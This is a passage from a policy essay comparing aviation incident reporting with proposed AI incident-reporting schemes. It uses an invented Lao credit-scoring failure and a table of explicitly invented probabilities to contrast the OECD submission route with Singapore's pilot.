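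Fear of blame also persists. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots flying in Greece said that stigma and career worries discourage reporting. Another study he cites found that in American commercial aviation, accidents help to predict later voluntary reports. People may report more readily after a crash reminds them why reporting matters. If so, a trial of AI incident reporting that starts in a year with few serious incidents could receive very few reports.

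The public aviation record is as uneven as the AI one, and common rules have evidently not been enough to prevent this. Kolomiiets combined 128 sources into a database of 279,485 occurrences. Four American data exports supplied 60.8% of the source records, a larger share than the United States has in the AIAAIC Repository. This is partly because Americans fly many small private aircraft and their government publishes the data in bulk. Only 10,757 occurrences, about 4%, appeared in the records of more than one authority.

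Two other features of aviation deserve copying more than its publicity. A state that cannot investigate an accident may delegate the job to another state or a regional body, and American investigators can formally take part in investigations abroad. Similarly, a country with no AI specialists could ask Singapore's institute to investigate for it, and an official from the developer's home country could help get the records. None of the AI proposals includes this, and it would require the American government, which has signed neither of the leaders' texts, to take part.

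### One credit-scoring failure, two routes

An imaginary lender in Laos buys scoring software from a foreign company, which sells the same product in Cambodia. The software scores applicants partly on how they use their phones. Families in two mountain districts share phones, so the software classifies their calls as erratic and rejects nearly everyone there. About 3,000 farmers cannot borrow for the planting season. One loan officer notices that she hasn't approved anyone from those districts in months.

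A local radio station broadcasts complaints about "the phone score". AIM never receives the story, because it relies on a feed of written news and nobody on the programme mentioned AI. If the OECD opens public submissions, the loan officer could report the problem. But she would need to know that the OECD exists, find a form she can read, and describe internal data that her employer would rather keep private. The OECD couldn't order the lender or the Lao central bank to confirm her account. If it accepted the report, anyone could read it, including a Cambodian regulator, a journalist and the farmers.

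Laos would first have to join Singapore's pilot, and it is on neither launch list. The participants would then have to decide that a small scoring model counts, although the talks began with frontier models. The lender would also have to tell the central bank, which it has little reason to do. If the central bank did find out, it could inspect the lender's records, confirm the pattern and warn its Cambodian counterpart confidentially within days, but the farmers might never hear about it.

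The next table puts invented numbers on each step.

| Step | OECD submissions | Singapore pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Laos takes part | Not needed | 30% |
| Somebody notices the pattern | 20% | 20% |
| That person or the lender reports it | 10% | 20% |
| The recipient accepts and shares the report | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that other countries learn of it | 1% | 0.6% |

Both chances are tiny, and neither design makes anyone more likely to notice the incident. If the central bank required lenders to publish approval rates by district, and this raised the chance of noticing from 20% to 80%, both chances would quadruple, to 4% and 2.4%. Translating the form into Lao would help only with the third step, and only on the OECD's route.

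The two designs would also be more useful together. The OECD could receive the loan officer's submission, withhold her name, and pass the allegation to a contact at the Lao central bank through Singapore's network. The central bank could then check the lender's records and report back. The WHO handles disease rumours in much the same way, but it can require a reply. The OECD could not, though it could still publish the allegation as unconfirmed and say how long it had been waiting for an answer.
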